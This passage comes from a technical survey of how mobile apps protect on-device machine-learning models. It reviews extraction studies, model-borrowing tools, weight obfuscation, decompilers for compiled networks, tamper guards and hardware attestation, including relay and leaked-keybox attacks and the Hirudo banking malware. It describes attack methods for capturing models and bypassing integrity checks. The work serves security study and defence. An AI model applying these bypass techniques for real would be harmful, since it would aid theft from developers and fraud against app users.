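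Finding a model among the saved blocks was fairly easy. Common formats contain recognisable markers or layer names. For unknown formats, the researchers looked for a block the same size as the encrypted file, because programmers usually reserve that much memory for the decrypted version.

Sun and colleagues selected 82 apps, got the AI feature to run in 29 and captured a model from 18 of those, which is 62% of the 29 and 22% of the 82. Their claim to have extracted models from 66% of the protected apps is misleading. Some of the other apps required a local bank account or phone number before the feature would start, so the test did not measure how well those apps protected their models. However, many developers had bought the same encrypted models from the same suppliers, so the 18 captures affected 347 apps.

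Extra encryption didn't stop the researchers. One loan app encrypted each model, packed them into an archive and encrypted that too, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory. A text-recognition app encrypted both its model and the JavaScript that ran it. The researchers' usual method failed on this app, so they saved its entire working memory and found the model there.

A malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that the model took as input. The researchers recovered the list by instrumenting the function that decrypted it.

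They had deliberately kept their methods simple and allowed themselves two hours per app. A more patient attacker could probably have captured some of the 11 models they missed.

### What larger studies add

Nayan and colleagues scanned about 210,000 Android apps dating from 2020 onwards and identified 16,500 models. Of these, 48.81% were unprotected, so an attacker could have read roughly 8,000 of them directly. A May 2026 review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues overstates this result when it says the study "successfully extracted 16,500 ML models".

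Many of the 16,500 were duplicates, and only 33.83% of the roughly 3,000 distinct models were unprotected. Models that appear in many apps are evidently less likely to be protected, perhaps because some are free and nobody needs to steal them. Nayan and colleagues also report that the unprotected share kept rising over the period. They suspect developers lack suitable tools, since most available tools work with only one framework or one manufacturer's devices.

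They also tried the memory capture method on ten encrypted models and got nothing useful. Some apps blocked instrumentation, and others required a foreign phone number or bank account. The best evidence on how often capture works in real apps is therefore still Sun and colleagues' sample of 29, which is small and old. The newest apps in the larger count date from about 2023, so neither study provides much evidence about the language models that apps have started shipping since.

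The failed attempts still show why encryption is worth using. One program can collect unencrypted models from thousands of apps overnight, but capturing an encrypted one may require somebody to register an account, find the right screen and inspect memory by hand. Huang and colleagues say that unusual encryption methods and inference engines make the work considerably harder. Automation may reduce this advantage. Huang and colleagues describe a tool, AdvDroid, that runs an app until it uses its model and then copies the model from memory. According to Nayan and colleagues, AdvDroid works out from the app's code which on-screen actions make the app use its model.

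### Making the app run its own model

DeMistify, which ran about 83% of the models it was tried on, leaves decryption to the app. Ren, Zuo and colleagues explain in *DeMistify* (2024) that a working app already contains code to check the licence, load the model and prepare its input. Their tool finds the functions through which the app's Java code calls the native library. It then works out their order and the values they need, and writes a script that calls them inside the running app with a picture the attacker chooses. The licence check succeeds because the app is genuine and uses its own licence.

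Writing each script took about a minute. The researchers obtained correct results from 1,250 of 1,511 popular Google Play apps, chosen by their install numbers in September 2021. The success rate varied with how the app stored its models:

| Stored form | Apps tested | Share in which the model could be reused |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, readable format | 401 | 68% |
| Custom format | 1,025 | 92% |
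| Encrypted | 85 | 45% |

A custom format gave no protection, because DeMistify doesn't need to read the file. Obfuscating names didn't help either. The tool succeeded on 88% of apps with obfuscated names and 76% of the rest. Encrypted models were harder to reuse, perhaps because developers who encrypt a model also tend to protect the code around it.

The overall rate would be lower for a random sample of AI apps, because the researchers started with 2,207 candidates and removed those that crashed, contained garbled code or had no identifiable AI feature. They also assumed that ordinary tools could unpack the apps, which excludes those with strong packers.

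### Apple's encrypted models

Core ML, Apple's system for running models in apps, lets developers encrypt models with a key held on Apple's server. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, by the security consultant Dawid Pastuszak (2026), examines this encryption. When a developer builds an app, Apple's software encrypts the model with AES-128 and uploads the key. The user's iPhone downloads the key when the app first runs. FairPlay, Apple's heavily obfuscated copy-protection system, handles the download and the decryption.

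Pastuszak worked out how Apple arranges the encrypted file and how to decrypt it with the key, but could not obtain the key. Pastuszak saw that the phone's request to Apple included a key number, the model's name and the developer's team number, but obfuscation hid how the phone built the request and how it later retrieved the stored key.

Pastuszak then attached a debugger to the running app, found where it requested a prediction from Core ML, and successfully called the same function with different inputs. Pastuszak calls the approach ugly but points out that it lets an attacker use other people's encrypted models.

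One consultant's failure to recover a key doesn't prove that nobody can. The article also doesn't describe any attempt to copy the decrypted weights from memory, the method Sun and colleagues used on Android, so it doesn't show whether that method would work against Core ML.

Pastuszak's method is closer to borrowing a model than stealing it, because it yields only the model's answers and needs the original app running on a suitable device. An update to the app may also break the script. Someone who had stolen the weights could run the model anywhere, retrain it, or calculate the gradients needed to fool it.

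Borrowing a model is enough for some purposes. Ren and colleagues suggest that an attacker could run apps in the cloud and offer their models as a free service. A borrower can also test altered pictures on a model as often as they like. But theft is the greater loss for most developers, because a rival company could hardly sell a photo app that needs another company's app running in the background. DeMistify's 83% is therefore not a rate of theft.

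### Tying correct answers to one app

A developer can also make a stolen copy give wrong answers. *MMGuard* (Hua, Li and Wang) presents a tool that changes a model's weights so that the model works properly only when the app supplies the right key.

The developer chooses a secret token. MMGuard hashes it and uses the result as the starting point for a random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same start. This gives a number k for each weight w in a selected layer. The model file then stores

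w′ = w − k

MMGuard also gives the layer an extra input. When the app runs the model, it recalculates k and passes it to this input, and the layer uses w′ + k, which equals w.

If w is 0.40 and k is 0.75, the file contains −0.35. The genuine app adds 0.75 and gets 0.40 back. A thief's app that adds 0.10 instead gets −0.25. A whole layer of wrong weights makes the model's answers useless. In the researchers' demonstration, the stolen model identified a picture of a table and chairs as a purse.

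To detect tampering, the app also hashes the model file at start-up and refuses to run the model if the hash differs from a stored value. MMGuard puts all this into a modified copy of the TensorFlow library, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the model or rewrite the app.

On five image classifiers, the changes added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up, an increase of 50% to 69%. Each prediction took at most 16 milliseconds longer.

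Hua and colleagues report that MMGuard automatically protected 37 of 58 real apps, or 64%. The survey by Huang and colleagues gives 37 of 43, which would be 86%, but the lower figure comes from MMGuard's developers. Most failures involved models that it couldn't decode, or layers and operations it didn't support.

One advantage of MMGuard over encrypting the file is that somebody who copies the loaded model from memory, as Sun and colleagues did, gets the altered weights and still needs k. But the app has to calculate k, so an attacker can instrument that step and record it. The token is also a weak secret by default, because MMGuard uses the app's signature, which anyone with the app can read.

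The start-up check has the same weakness, because an attacker who can edit the library can remove the comparison. The researchers propose keeping the stored values in protected hardware or on a server, but the library still has to receive and act on them. Huang and colleagues consider this reliance on client code the main unsolved problem with the approach. *AUTHNET*, by Cai, Xiang and colleagues, moves the authentication into the neural network itself, so there is at least no separate comparison to delete.

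MMGuard also doesn't protect against borrowing, because the genuine app supplies the right key whenever it runs the model, even when someone else's script has chosen the picture.

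## Disguising the structure and weights of the model

Model obfuscation rewrites a model's structure or weights so that the model produces the same outputs but is harder to recover. It usually needs no key, unlike MMGuard, which stores altered weights and needs a key to correct them whenever the app runs the model. Some versions of obfuscation keep part of the disguise in place even while the model runs.

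### Rewriting two layers without changing their answers

A simple layer of a neural network multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix of weights. If x is the input and two such layers have weights W1 and W2, the answer is W2 W1 x. The developer can choose any matrix A that has an inverse, written A⁻¹, which undoes the effect of A. The app then ships A W1 in place of W1, and W2 A⁻¹ in place of W2. The answer doesn't change, because A⁻¹ cancels A:

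(W2 A⁻¹)(A W1) x = W2 W1 x

Here is an example with small matrices:

```
W1 = | 2  1 |     W2 = | 1  0 |     A = | 1  1 |
     | 1  3 |          | 2  1 |         | 0  1 |

A W1 = | 3  4 |     W2 A⁻¹ = | 1  -1 |
       | 1  3 |              | 2  -1 |
```

Given the input (1, −1), the original first layer outputs (1, −2), and the second layer turns that into (1, 0). The disguised first layer outputs (−1, −2), but the disguised second layer still produces (1, 0).

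Real networks rarely have two such layers in a row, since a single matrix could replace both. They usually have a step between them, often ReLU, which changes every negative number to 0. This disguise fails with ReLU. The original network turns (1, −2) into (1, 0) and outputs (1, 2), while the disguised one turns (−1, −2) into (0, 0) and outputs (0, 0).

To be safe for every input, A must give the same result whether it comes before or after ReLU. Suppose one row of A contains the numbers p and q, and the first layer outputs z1 and z2. Then we need

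ReLU(p z1 + q z2) = p ReLU(z1) + q ReLU(z2)

Setting z1 = 1 and z2 = 0 makes the right side p. The left side can't be negative, so p can't be either, and the same argument applies to q. If p and q were both positive, then setting z1 = 1 and z2 to a large enough negative number would make the left side 0 and the right side p, which is a contradiction. So at least one of them must be 0.

Each row of A can thus contain only one number other than 0, and that number must be positive. Because A has an inverse, these numbers must also be in different columns. All A can do is reorder the first layer's outputs and multiply each by a positive number. For example, A could swap the two outputs, multiplying the first by 2 and the second by 5:

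```
A = | 0  5 |     A W1 = | 5  15 |     W2 A⁻¹ = |  0   0.5 |
    | 2  0 |            | 4   2 |              | 0.2   1  |
```

The first layer now outputs (−10, 2), ReLU changes this to (0, 2), and the second layer gives the correct answer, (1, 2).

All the weights in A W1 have changed, but the row (2, 1) has become (4, 2), which has the same proportions. An attacker who has the public model the developer started from can look for matching proportions. Huang and colleagues describe ArrowMatch, an attack that does this to weight disguises relying on protected hardware. The disguised weights are also a working model, so the disguise doesn't stop someone who only wants to run a copy.

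### ModelObfuscator's five changes

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, take a different approach. Their tool makes the TFLite file misleading and builds a modified inference engine that still performs the original calculation. It makes five changes:

1. Renaming gives every layer a random name. A Conv2D layer, which slides a small filter across a picture, might become "Tozwyu". Two layers of the same type get different names.
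2. Parameter encapsulation moves the weights out of the model file and into the engine's code for each layer.
3. Structure obfuscation writes false output sizes into the file, either random ones or the largest size in the model for every layer.
4. Shortcut injection adds false connections between layers.
5. Extra layer injection adds layers that have no effect on the answer.

The researchers applied all five techniques to ten models, and the models' outputs on 1,000 random inputs did not change. Ordinary conversion tools could no longer read the models. Predictions took about 1% longer on average, and peak memory use rose by about 20%, from 62.2 to 74.8 MB.

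The disguised model file is only a few kilobytes, but the engine grows by more than the file shrinks because it needs separate code for each renamed layer. The whole package grew by 3.2 to 59.8 MB, and the upper end of that range is a lot to add to a phone app. The largest increase was for MiDaS, which estimates distances in a picture. Its file shrank by 66.3 MB while the engine grew by 126.1 MB.

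### Watching the engine at work

A year later, *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed how to undo most of this disguise. The same researcher led both projects. The paper's attack tool, DLModelExplorer, instruments the engine to recover the model.

The engine must use a layer's name to find the code that does the layer's calculation, even if the name has been disguised. TFLite is open source, so an attacker can see that this code first assembles the weights in memory. DLModelExplorer inserts its own code at that point and saves the weights.

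To find the fake layers, the tool makes one layer at a time copy its input to its output. If the model's final output stays the same, the layer is fake. The tool then works out what each real layer does from the sizes of its input, output and weights. For layers without weights, it tries known operations on the recorded input until one produces the recorded output.

In 5 to 20 minutes per model, the attack recovered 98.76% of the weights and correctly classified 99.89% of the layers as real or fake. The researchers left out the false sizes and shortcuts because they considered them even easier to defeat. TFLite has an official function that returns the real sizes, and an attacker can delete a suspicious shortcut and see whether the model still works.

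### Coupling one layer to another

DynaMO, the defence in the same paper, never restores the original weights. It multiplies one layer's weights by a number a, and a later layer's weights by 1/a to compensate. This is the simplest A that works with ReLU, since it scales every output equally. The tool picks the pairs of layers at random, and the two needn't be adjacent. An attacker who records the weights while the app runs gets the scaled ones.

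The extra layers can now do some of the scaling, so they affect the model's output. Replacing one with an operation that only copies its input changes that output, and DLModelExplorer wrongly classifies the extra layer as real.

Many models on phones use a version of ReLU that also reduces any number above 6 to 6. If a = 2, an output of 4 becomes 8, the limit cuts it to 6, and halving it gives 3 instead of 4. DynaMO therefore uses values of a between 0 and 1 for such layers, and applies the limit again after undoing the scaling. With a = 0.5, an output of 10 becomes 5, stays below the limit, returns to 10 and is then cut to 6, as in the original model.

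Against DynaMO, DLModelExplorer recovered 52.52% of the weights and identified only 0.5% of the fake layers. Average memory use was 28.1% higher than for the unprotected models, rising from 58.4 to 74.8 MB. Most of the increase comes from the ModelObfuscator changes that DynaMO builds on, which alone raised memory use to 72.8 MB. Coupling added the other 2 MB. On a phone, predictions took about 1% longer than with no protection.

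The fall from 98.76% to 52.52% makes DynaMO look stronger than it is. The test counts a weight as recovered only if it matches the original almost exactly, so scaled weights fail even though they are correct for the scaled network. An attacker who saved all of them and worked out every layer's operation could rebuild a model that gives the right answers. DLModelExplorer couldn't do this because it identified the operations of only 57.60% of the layers. However, the researchers designed it to attack the earlier tool and didn't test a version that expects coupled layers.

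### Replacing the model file with a program

*Model-less Is the Best Model* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2024) removes the model file. Its tool, CustomDLCoder, traces a running TFLite model to find which parts of the TFLite engine's source code each layer uses. It copies those parts, fills in the weights and settings, and arranges them into a C++ program that runs only this model. The developer compiles the program and ships it in place of both the model file and the general engine.

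Unusually for a protection, this makes the app more efficient. In tests on 11 models, including the language model GPT-2, the programs gave exactly the same answers as TFLite, and on a phone they ran 24.3% faster and used 36.0% less memory. On a desktop processor they ran 21.8% faster and used 68.8% less memory, but the researchers ran TFLite through Python and their own programs directly in C++, which probably exaggerates the difference in speed.

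A keyword search for model files found all 11 models after ModelObfuscator had disguised them, because they were still TFLite files. It found none of the programs generated by CustomDLCoder. The other attacks in the test also needed a model file to open or compare, so they were almost certain to fail against these programs. Zhou and colleagues didn't try to decompile them.

Developers can also turn a model into machine code with a compiler such as TVM or Glow, though companies use these mainly for speed. The compiler converts each layer into a function and often merges small steps, such as ReLU, into the layer before them. The weights usually remain together as a block of data. For one image classifier compiled with TVM, the code takes up about 0.17 MB and the weights 44.7 MB.

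### Decompilers for compiled networks

Ordinary decompilers would show such a model as pages of loops and arithmetic, but specialised ones such as REDLC turn it back into layers. *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2025) explains why this is easier than it sounds. Each function normally contains only one complicated operation. The code also takes almost the same path whatever the input, so an attacker can run it on random numbers and see nearly everything it does.

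In addition, each number in a layer's output comes from the same kind of formula, so recovering one formula is often enough. Suppose an attacker finds that a function calculates its first output like this:

out0 = in0 × w0 + in1 × w1 + in3 × w2 + in4 × w3

If the input is a 3 × 3 picture numbered row by row from 0 to 8, positions 0, 1, 3 and 4 form its top left 2 × 2 square. The function must be sliding a 2 × 2 filter with weights w0 to w3 across the picture.

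DnD recognises layers from the pattern of loops in the code, without running it. BTD, the tool from *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022), records the instructions as the model runs and derives formulas like the one above. *NeuroDeX* combines such recordings with GPT-4o, a language model that reads the decompiled code and identifies the operation.

| Tool | Reported recovery | Conditions |
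|---|---|---|
| DnD | All 82 functions in three image models | Obfuscation must not change the loops |
| BTD, extended by Zhong and colleagues | All 546 functions in three image and three language models | The attacker must be able to run the code |
| NeuroDeX, full-size weights | The right operation for 99.22% of layers compiled with TVM and 97.62% with Glow | No obfuscation; image models only; some errors need repair by hand |
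| NeuroDeX, quantized weights | A model that agrees with the original's first choice on 72% of pictures, on average | The same, plus 5,000 pictures for adjusting the scales |

The first three rows count the functions or layers identified rather than working models. After the errors were repaired, NeuroDeX produced nearly identical copies of the models with full-size weights. The survey by Huang and colleagues gives no recovery rate for REDLC.

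The last row may be the most relevant to phones, since developers often quantize phone models. Agreement varied widely around the average, falling as low as 26.4% when the compiler used one scale for the whole model but staying at or above 73.0% when it chose scales layer by layer. Even the poor copies contained a lot of the original. A network with the same structure, trained from scratch on the same 5,000 pictures, agreed with the original at most 0.6% of the time.

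Results can also depend on the compiler version. The original BTD used a trained classifier to name operations, but *NeuroDeX* found that much of the classifier's training data also appeared in its test data. With the overlap removed, the classifier correctly identified an average of only 55% to 80% of operations, depending on the compiler and version. The extended BTD in the table derives the operation from the formula instead.

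### Defences built for compiled networks

Since a compiled model is a program, a developer can run an ordinary code obfuscator on it. Zhong and colleagues tried four obfuscators, and three stopped DnD completely because they changed the loops. But the extended BTD recovered 98.5% of the functions across all four. It missed only 24 functions, where its recordings exceeded a one-terabyte limit.

Mixed boolean-arithmetic can't disguise most of these models' calculations because they use floating-point numbers. The strongest obfuscators also made the models far too slow: Tigress, which uses virtualization, slowed them by a factor of 194 to 633. It raised the recorded attack time for the image models from 38 minutes to almost seven days, but few users would wait several minutes for a prediction.

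The same researchers then built NeuroShield, which obfuscates the network during compilation. It merges several complicated layers into one function so that an attacker can no longer study them separately. It also adds fake layers that run only under certain conditions, which depend on the data. For example, if a value inside the network always lay between 1.5 and 2.5 during training, the program can run the real layer when the value is in that range and fake ones when it isn't. BTD's random inputs usually trigger the fake layers. NeuroShield also reorders the loops so that no output is complete until near the end, which makes recordings longer.

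BTD recovered only 1 of 33 functions (3.03%) from the protected image models, and 201 of 426 (47.18%) from the language models, whose many cross-connections make layers harder to merge. Predictions took 7.8% to 36.1% longer. The code grew to as much as three times its original size, but this matters little because the weights are much larger than the code.

The fake layers can also cause wrong answers, because a genuine input may push a number outside its expected range. Five of the six models lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on test data. The sixth, trained on only 4,674 examples, fell from 89.31% to 85.96%. Zhong and colleagues recommend widening the ranges by about half.

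NeuroShield's low recovery rates depend on attackers lacking realistic inputs. Zhong and colleagues argue that attackers rarely know how to prepare such inputs, partly because some services prepare the data on the user's device and run the model elsewhere. In a phone app, though, the preparation code is on the same device as the model, so an attacker could give the photo app an ordinary photo and record what the program does. It would nearly always follow the real path. Merging layers would still help. On its own, it cut BTD's recovery to 12.12% for image models and 62.21% for language models, and these figures may be a better guide to the protection an app would get.

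### Running the model in disguise

Huang and colleagues identify a limit that all these methods share. When the genuine app runs the model, the hidden parts must still combine into the original function, and someone who controls the device can record the process. A developer can make the recording longer or harder to interpret, but can't leave out any step the model's output depends on.

Huawei's MindSpore can make a disguised model depend on a secret input, much like MMGuard's key, but Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker can find the secret input in the app's code.

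Many attackers don't need to recover the original model. If the photo app's developer protects its blur model with ModelObfuscator, a rival can copy the misleading file together with the modified engine and use them to process pictures. The layer called "Tozwyu" works just as well in the rival's app. A program made by CustomDLCoder may be even simpler to copy, since it contains everything needed to run the model. DeMistify's success with custom formats suggests that such copying is practical.

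However, it is hard to get gradients from a copy like this, and gradients help attackers find inputs that fool a model. Model obfuscation is therefore more useful for an image filter like SafetyCore's, which attackers want to fool, than for the blur model, where a rival only wants the blurred pictures.

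## Detecting tampering on the device and checking the client from a server

Obfuscating the photo app's filter makes the model harder to recover, but an attacker can still edit the code that acts on the model's score. To detect such changes, the app can inspect itself and the phone it runs on, or a server can require evidence about both before it answers a request.

### What a signature or a hash proves

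Android installs an app update only if the same key signed both the update and the installed version. A valid signature doesn't show that the code is harmless, or that the developer is still the only person with the key.

Some developers publish their signing keys by mistake. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection*, searched public projects on GitHub and found 5,673 signing keys that they could unlock with passwords from the same projects. They matched these keys to 278 of the more than 4,000 apps they had collected, and 252 of the 278 came pre-installed on phones from seven manufacturers. They also showed on a test phone that an altered app could replace the genuine one. They put the number of affected users at over 10 billion, which exceeds the world's population and so must count many people more than once.

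A hash can guard the model file in a similar way. A start-up check like MMGuard's comes down to one line:

```
if (hash(modelFile) != expected) exit();
```

A match proves that the file is the one the developer hashed. If the developer had unknowingly adopted a model with a backdoor, the hash would still match.

These checks work well against someone who controls only the file. Suppose the app downloads a new model and checks the developer's signature on it. An attacker on the network can substitute another file but can't sign the replacement, so the app rejects it. The phone's owner, however, can get around the checks by editing the app to change the stored hash or delete the line above.

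An app can also compare its own signing certificate with a stored copy, or use Android to check which app store installed it. Quarkslab calls the certificate check easy to bypass once an attacker knows about it. Such checks still stop simple tools, and they blocked some of the automated model replacements that Li and colleagues tried.

### Guards that check one another

An attacker can remove a single check with one edit, so Chang and Atallah proposed spreading many small guards through the program. Each guard calculates a checksum over a section of the program's code, and some of those sections contain other guards.

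Suppose guard A detects changes to the score limit in an age check, guard B detects changes to A, guard C detects changes to B, and A also detects changes to C. To change the limit undetected, an attacker has to disable all three guards at the same time, and a real program might contain hundreds of them. According to a patent document from the European Patent Office, a single intact function in such an arrangement is enough to detect a change in at least one other.

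*A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2005) describes a way to defeat the whole network of guards without locating any of them. A processor reads memory both to fetch instructions and to load data. A guard loads the program's code as data, and normally this is the same code that the processor runs. The attacker changes the operating system so that the two kinds of read go to different copies. The processor then runs a copy in which the age limit is 0.1, while the guards read the original, where it is still 0.8, and calculate the correct checksums.

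The attack relies on ordinary processor features. *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005) lists the affected designs, including the ARM family used in most phones and the x86 family used in most PCs. But the attacker needs control of the operating system, which is much easier to get on a PC or an unlocked Android phone than on an iPhone.

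A program can test for the two-copy trick by rewriting one of its own instructions and then running it. If the old instruction still runs, the program has two copies of its code. But iPhones don't let ordinary apps rewrite their own code, and an attacker who finds the test can remove it.

Guards are still useful against less thorough attackers. Instrumentation tools often change the first few instructions of a function in memory without changing the file on disk, so the app's signature stays valid but a guard's checksum no longer matches. Guards are easier to build in native code because, as Quarkslab points out, Java code on Android can't read its own bytecode in the same way.

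### Looking for the attacker's tools

Runtime checks look for debuggers, instrumentation, emulators and rooted phones (those whose owner has gained full administrative rights). The middle column of the table gives examples from Quarkslab.

| What the app looks for | Evidence | Who else might set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Debugger | Another process is tracing the app, or a short stretch of code takes too long | People with slow phones |
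| Rooting | A program that grants administrative rights, or a system with a test signature | Owners who rooted the phone for other reasons |
| Instrumentation | An unexpected library in the app's memory, or a particular open port | People running other software that uses the port |
| Emulator | Names of simulated hardware, or one of a few fixed phone numbers | Testers, and people who run phone apps on a PC |

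Some checks also hinder the attacker. On Android, only one process can trace a given process at a time, so an app can start a second process to trace the first and keep an outside debugger from attaching.

An attacker with administrative rights can rename the files an app looks for, or intercept the app's check and return a result that shows nothing wrong. Vendors then look for traces of the new method of hiding. Whichever side acted last has the advantage, but the process slows attackers down. Nayan and colleagues failed to capture encrypted models partly because their instrumentation was blocked.

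Companies sell these checks in packages that a developer can add to a finished app, but someone who learns to defeat one package can attack every app that uses it. In 2018, Haupert and colleagues presented two attacks on Promon Shield, a leading product of this kind. One removed the protection from the app's files, and the other switched it off while the app ran. Promon has had years to change its product since then, so the result is stronger evidence about the approach than about the current version.

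OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards, treats such measures as a supplement to other security controls. Under the resilience section of its mobile standard, MASVS, apps should check the integrity of the platform, resist tampering, and hinder static and dynamic analysis. OWASP says that an app without these measures isn't necessarily vulnerable, and that an app with them must still meet the standard's other security requirements. By that reasoning, adding a root check doesn't make it safe to leave an access key in the app.

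### What the app does when a check fails

Most checks end in a branch, like the `exit()` line above. An attacker can delete the branch without understanding how the check works. The developer can avoid this by using the check's result in a calculation that the app needs.

Let K be the key that decrypts the model, and H the hash of the code the developer wants to protect. The app ships with M = K ^ H, where ^ again gives 1 wherever two binary digits differ. When it runs, it hashes its own code and calculates M ^ H to get K back. Here is an example with very short numbers:

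| | Hash of the code | M | M ^ hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine app | 1010 | 0110 | 1100, the right key |
| Edited app | 1011 | 0110 | 1101, a wrong key |

The edited app can't decrypt its model, and it contains no comparison to delete. An attacker can still record K in the genuine app and insert it into the edited one, as with a key calculated from the signing certificate. The attack by Wurster and colleagues also works, because the app would hash the original copy of the code.

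The method needs a value that is hard to guess and the same on every honest user's device, such as a hash of the code. The result of a debugger check is unsuitable because it can only be yes or no, and the attacker knows which answer is required.

The developer also has to decide what users will see when the app detects tampering. If the app closes at once with an explanation, honest users know what happened, but attackers learn roughly where the check is. Closing several minutes later makes the check harder to find but makes the app look unreliable. The app can also continue normally and alert the server, though an attacker who notices the alert can block it.

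A plausible wrong answer probably wastes the most of an attacker's time. The photo app might blur the wrong edge of a face, and the attacker could spend days looking for a mistake in their own edit. An honest user who sets off the check also gets the wrong answer, without any warning. That is only annoying in a photo app, but it could do harm in an app that examines moles or reads out banknotes, so the developer should make that kind of app fail visibly.

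False alarms can outnumber attacks. Suppose an app has a million users and 1,000 of them tamper with it. If a check catches all 1,000 but also flags 1% of the other users, it flags 9,990 honest people, about ten for every attacker.

### Attestation step by step

All the checks so far run on a device that the attacker controls. With attestation, another party signs the evidence and the developer's server decides what to do with it. Google's current service for Android apps is Play Integrity. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023) sets out the steps for its predecessor, SafetyNet, and a basic Play Integrity request is similar. For the photo app's chatbot, it would go like this:

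1. The developer's server creates a nonce, a random value that it will accept only once, and sends it to the app.
2. The app passes the nonce to Google's software on the phone, which examines the device and reports to Google's servers.
3. Google sends back a signed verdict that includes the nonce.
4. The app forwards the verdict to the developer's server.
5. The server checks the signature and the nonce, reads the verdict, and decides whether to answer.

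Without the nonce, an attacker could record one good verdict and reuse it for every request. The developer can also tie the nonce to the contents of a request, so that nobody can attach the verdict to a different request. *I-HITL* (2026) presents a system that has a person approve an AI agent's actions and requires a new verdict for every approval.

According to the Android Developers Blog (2025), one part of the verdict shows whether Google Play recognises the app as an unmodified copy, and another shows whether the device is genuine and certified. A third shows whether the user installed or paid for the app through Google Play, so the server no longer has to trust a payment check inside the app.

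The strictest device result relies on secure hardware, as *Bypassing Android Hardware Attestation from the Analyst's Chair* (Le Guevel, 2026) explains. As the phone starts, each stage of its software checks the next before running it, and the secure hardware receives the result before Android is running. Later, an app can ask this hardware to create a key. The hardware issues a certificate for the key, includes the server's nonce and the result of the start-up checks in it, and signs it with another key that Android can't read. Rooting usually requires unlocking the bootloader, the program that starts Android. The certificate records whether the bootloader is unlocked, and administrative rights don't let the owner change that record.

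Apple's App Attest also starts with a key that the phone's secure hardware creates and never releases. The server sends a nonce, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app on a genuine Apple device. The server stores the matching public key. The app then signs important requests with the private key and includes a counter that only goes up, so the server can reject replayed requests.

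Few Android apps use attestation, even though almost all modern phones have suitable hardware, according to *KeyDroid* (2025). In *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) examined 125,421 Android packages from April 2025 and found that 6,281 (5%) call Play Integrity. They deliberately included banking, cryptocurrency and government apps, so the share among ordinary apps may well be lower. In most cases the call came from a third-party component, and some developers may not know it is there. Many government apps still referred to SafetyNet, which Google has replaced.

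### Honest users who fail

The server can respond to a poor verdict by lowering the user's daily allowance or asking them to log in again, instead of refusing the request. On Android 13 and later, Google now gives its strong device result only to phones with a security update from the past year. Android Developers' *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* expected this change to reduce strong results by about 14.5%. If the photo app required a strong result, it would turn away many honest users with older phones.

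Alternative versions of Android also cause false alarms. The GrapheneOS project, which makes one, argues that developers should check hardware attestation directly. It has an interest in getting its own system accepted, but it is right that direct checks let developers choose to accept other operating systems.

A poorly maintained server can also reject honest users. On 10 April 2026, Google began using a new root certificate, which verifies all the others. Bayton warns that any server without the new certificate now rejects most modern Android phones.

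### What attestation does not prove

Attestation checks the app and the device but not the pictures the model receives, so it wouldn't have stopped the altered pictures that fooled SafetyCore. It also can't show that a face in a selfie belongs to the person holding the phone.

Attestation also can't rule out every change to a running system. Android's hardware certificate describes how the phone booted, and malware can take control afterwards. Apple acknowledges in its documentation that App Attest can't definitively identify a device with a compromised operating system.

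Android's certificate also doesn't show that the phone that made it is the one talking to the server, as Le Guevel demonstrated with two phones. When the app requested a certificate on a rooted phone, instrumentation passed the server's nonce to a second, unmodified phone and returned that phone's certificate to the app. The demonstration server accepted the certificate because every statement in it was true of the second phone.

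Le Guevel notes that this works only for a one-time check. A server can require the app to sign every later request with the certified key, as App Attest allows. The key can't leave the second phone, so the attacker would have to send each request through that phone. The attacker can still do this, but it's harder to run thousands of fake clients from one phone that way.

Like Google's design, version 2 of Samsung's Knox attestation is open to a relay attack. Moreira and Oswald found the attack using software that searches security protocols for flaws, and they describe it in *Symbolic verification for device and application integrity remote attestation protocols on Android*.

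Mistakes on the server can make the other protections ineffective. Black Hat's *Breaking Chains* (2025) describes a talk on several certificate-handling flaws in one implementation of Android key attestation. If a server accepts weaker evidence from phones without secure hardware, attackers can also pretend that their phones lack it.

### Leaked keys and the Hirudo malware

Anyone who obtains a phone's attestation key can sign false certificates. Manufacturers of many older phones installed the same key across a whole batch, so one leak lets an attacker impersonate any phone in that batch. Guardsquare (2026), which sells app protection, reports that people share such keys online in files called keyboxes. Some of the keys come from manufacturers, who may leak them knowingly or not, and others from flaws in the secure hardware.

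Google publishes a list of revoked keys, which servers are supposed to check. A leaked key works until Google notices the leak. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claims that the company spots misused keyboxes two months earlier on average, but Licel advertises a service that does this. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* argues that leaks have surprisingly little effect on most deployments and mainly harm services that use attestation to decide whom to let in. The photo app's chatbot would be one of these services.

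Newer phones each get their own short-lived certificates from Google, so Google can stop certifying one phone without affecting a whole batch. Phones that launch with Android 16 use only this system. Leaked batch keys should matter less as older phones go out of use.

In October 2026, ThreatFabric's *Hirudo* described malware that targets both local checks and attestation. Victims install a shopping or video app that contains the malware, disguised as an update. If the malware finds one of eight Indonesian banking apps, it shows another fake update, opens Android's uninstaller for the genuine app, and installs a patched copy. It has to remove the original because the copy has a different signature. The bank's code is almost unchanged, but added code intercepts the app's checks for signatures, screen capture and Play Integrity.

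Talsec's *[Alert] Hirudo* adds that the patched apps sign key attestations with a leaked keybox and fetch forged Play Integrity verdicts from the attackers' server. Talsec sells a competing form of attestation, but by its own account the leaked certificates were already on Google's revocation list, so a bank server that checked the list would have rejected them. A server that checked Google's signature should also have rejected the forged verdicts.

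Hirudo also weakens the objection that attackers can rarely get a repackaged app onto someone else's phone, though ThreatFabric points out that the victim can still interrupt the replacement. Data from the attackers' systems contained thousands of stolen credential and device records, but these cover the whole campaign, so they don't show how many people got a patched banking app.

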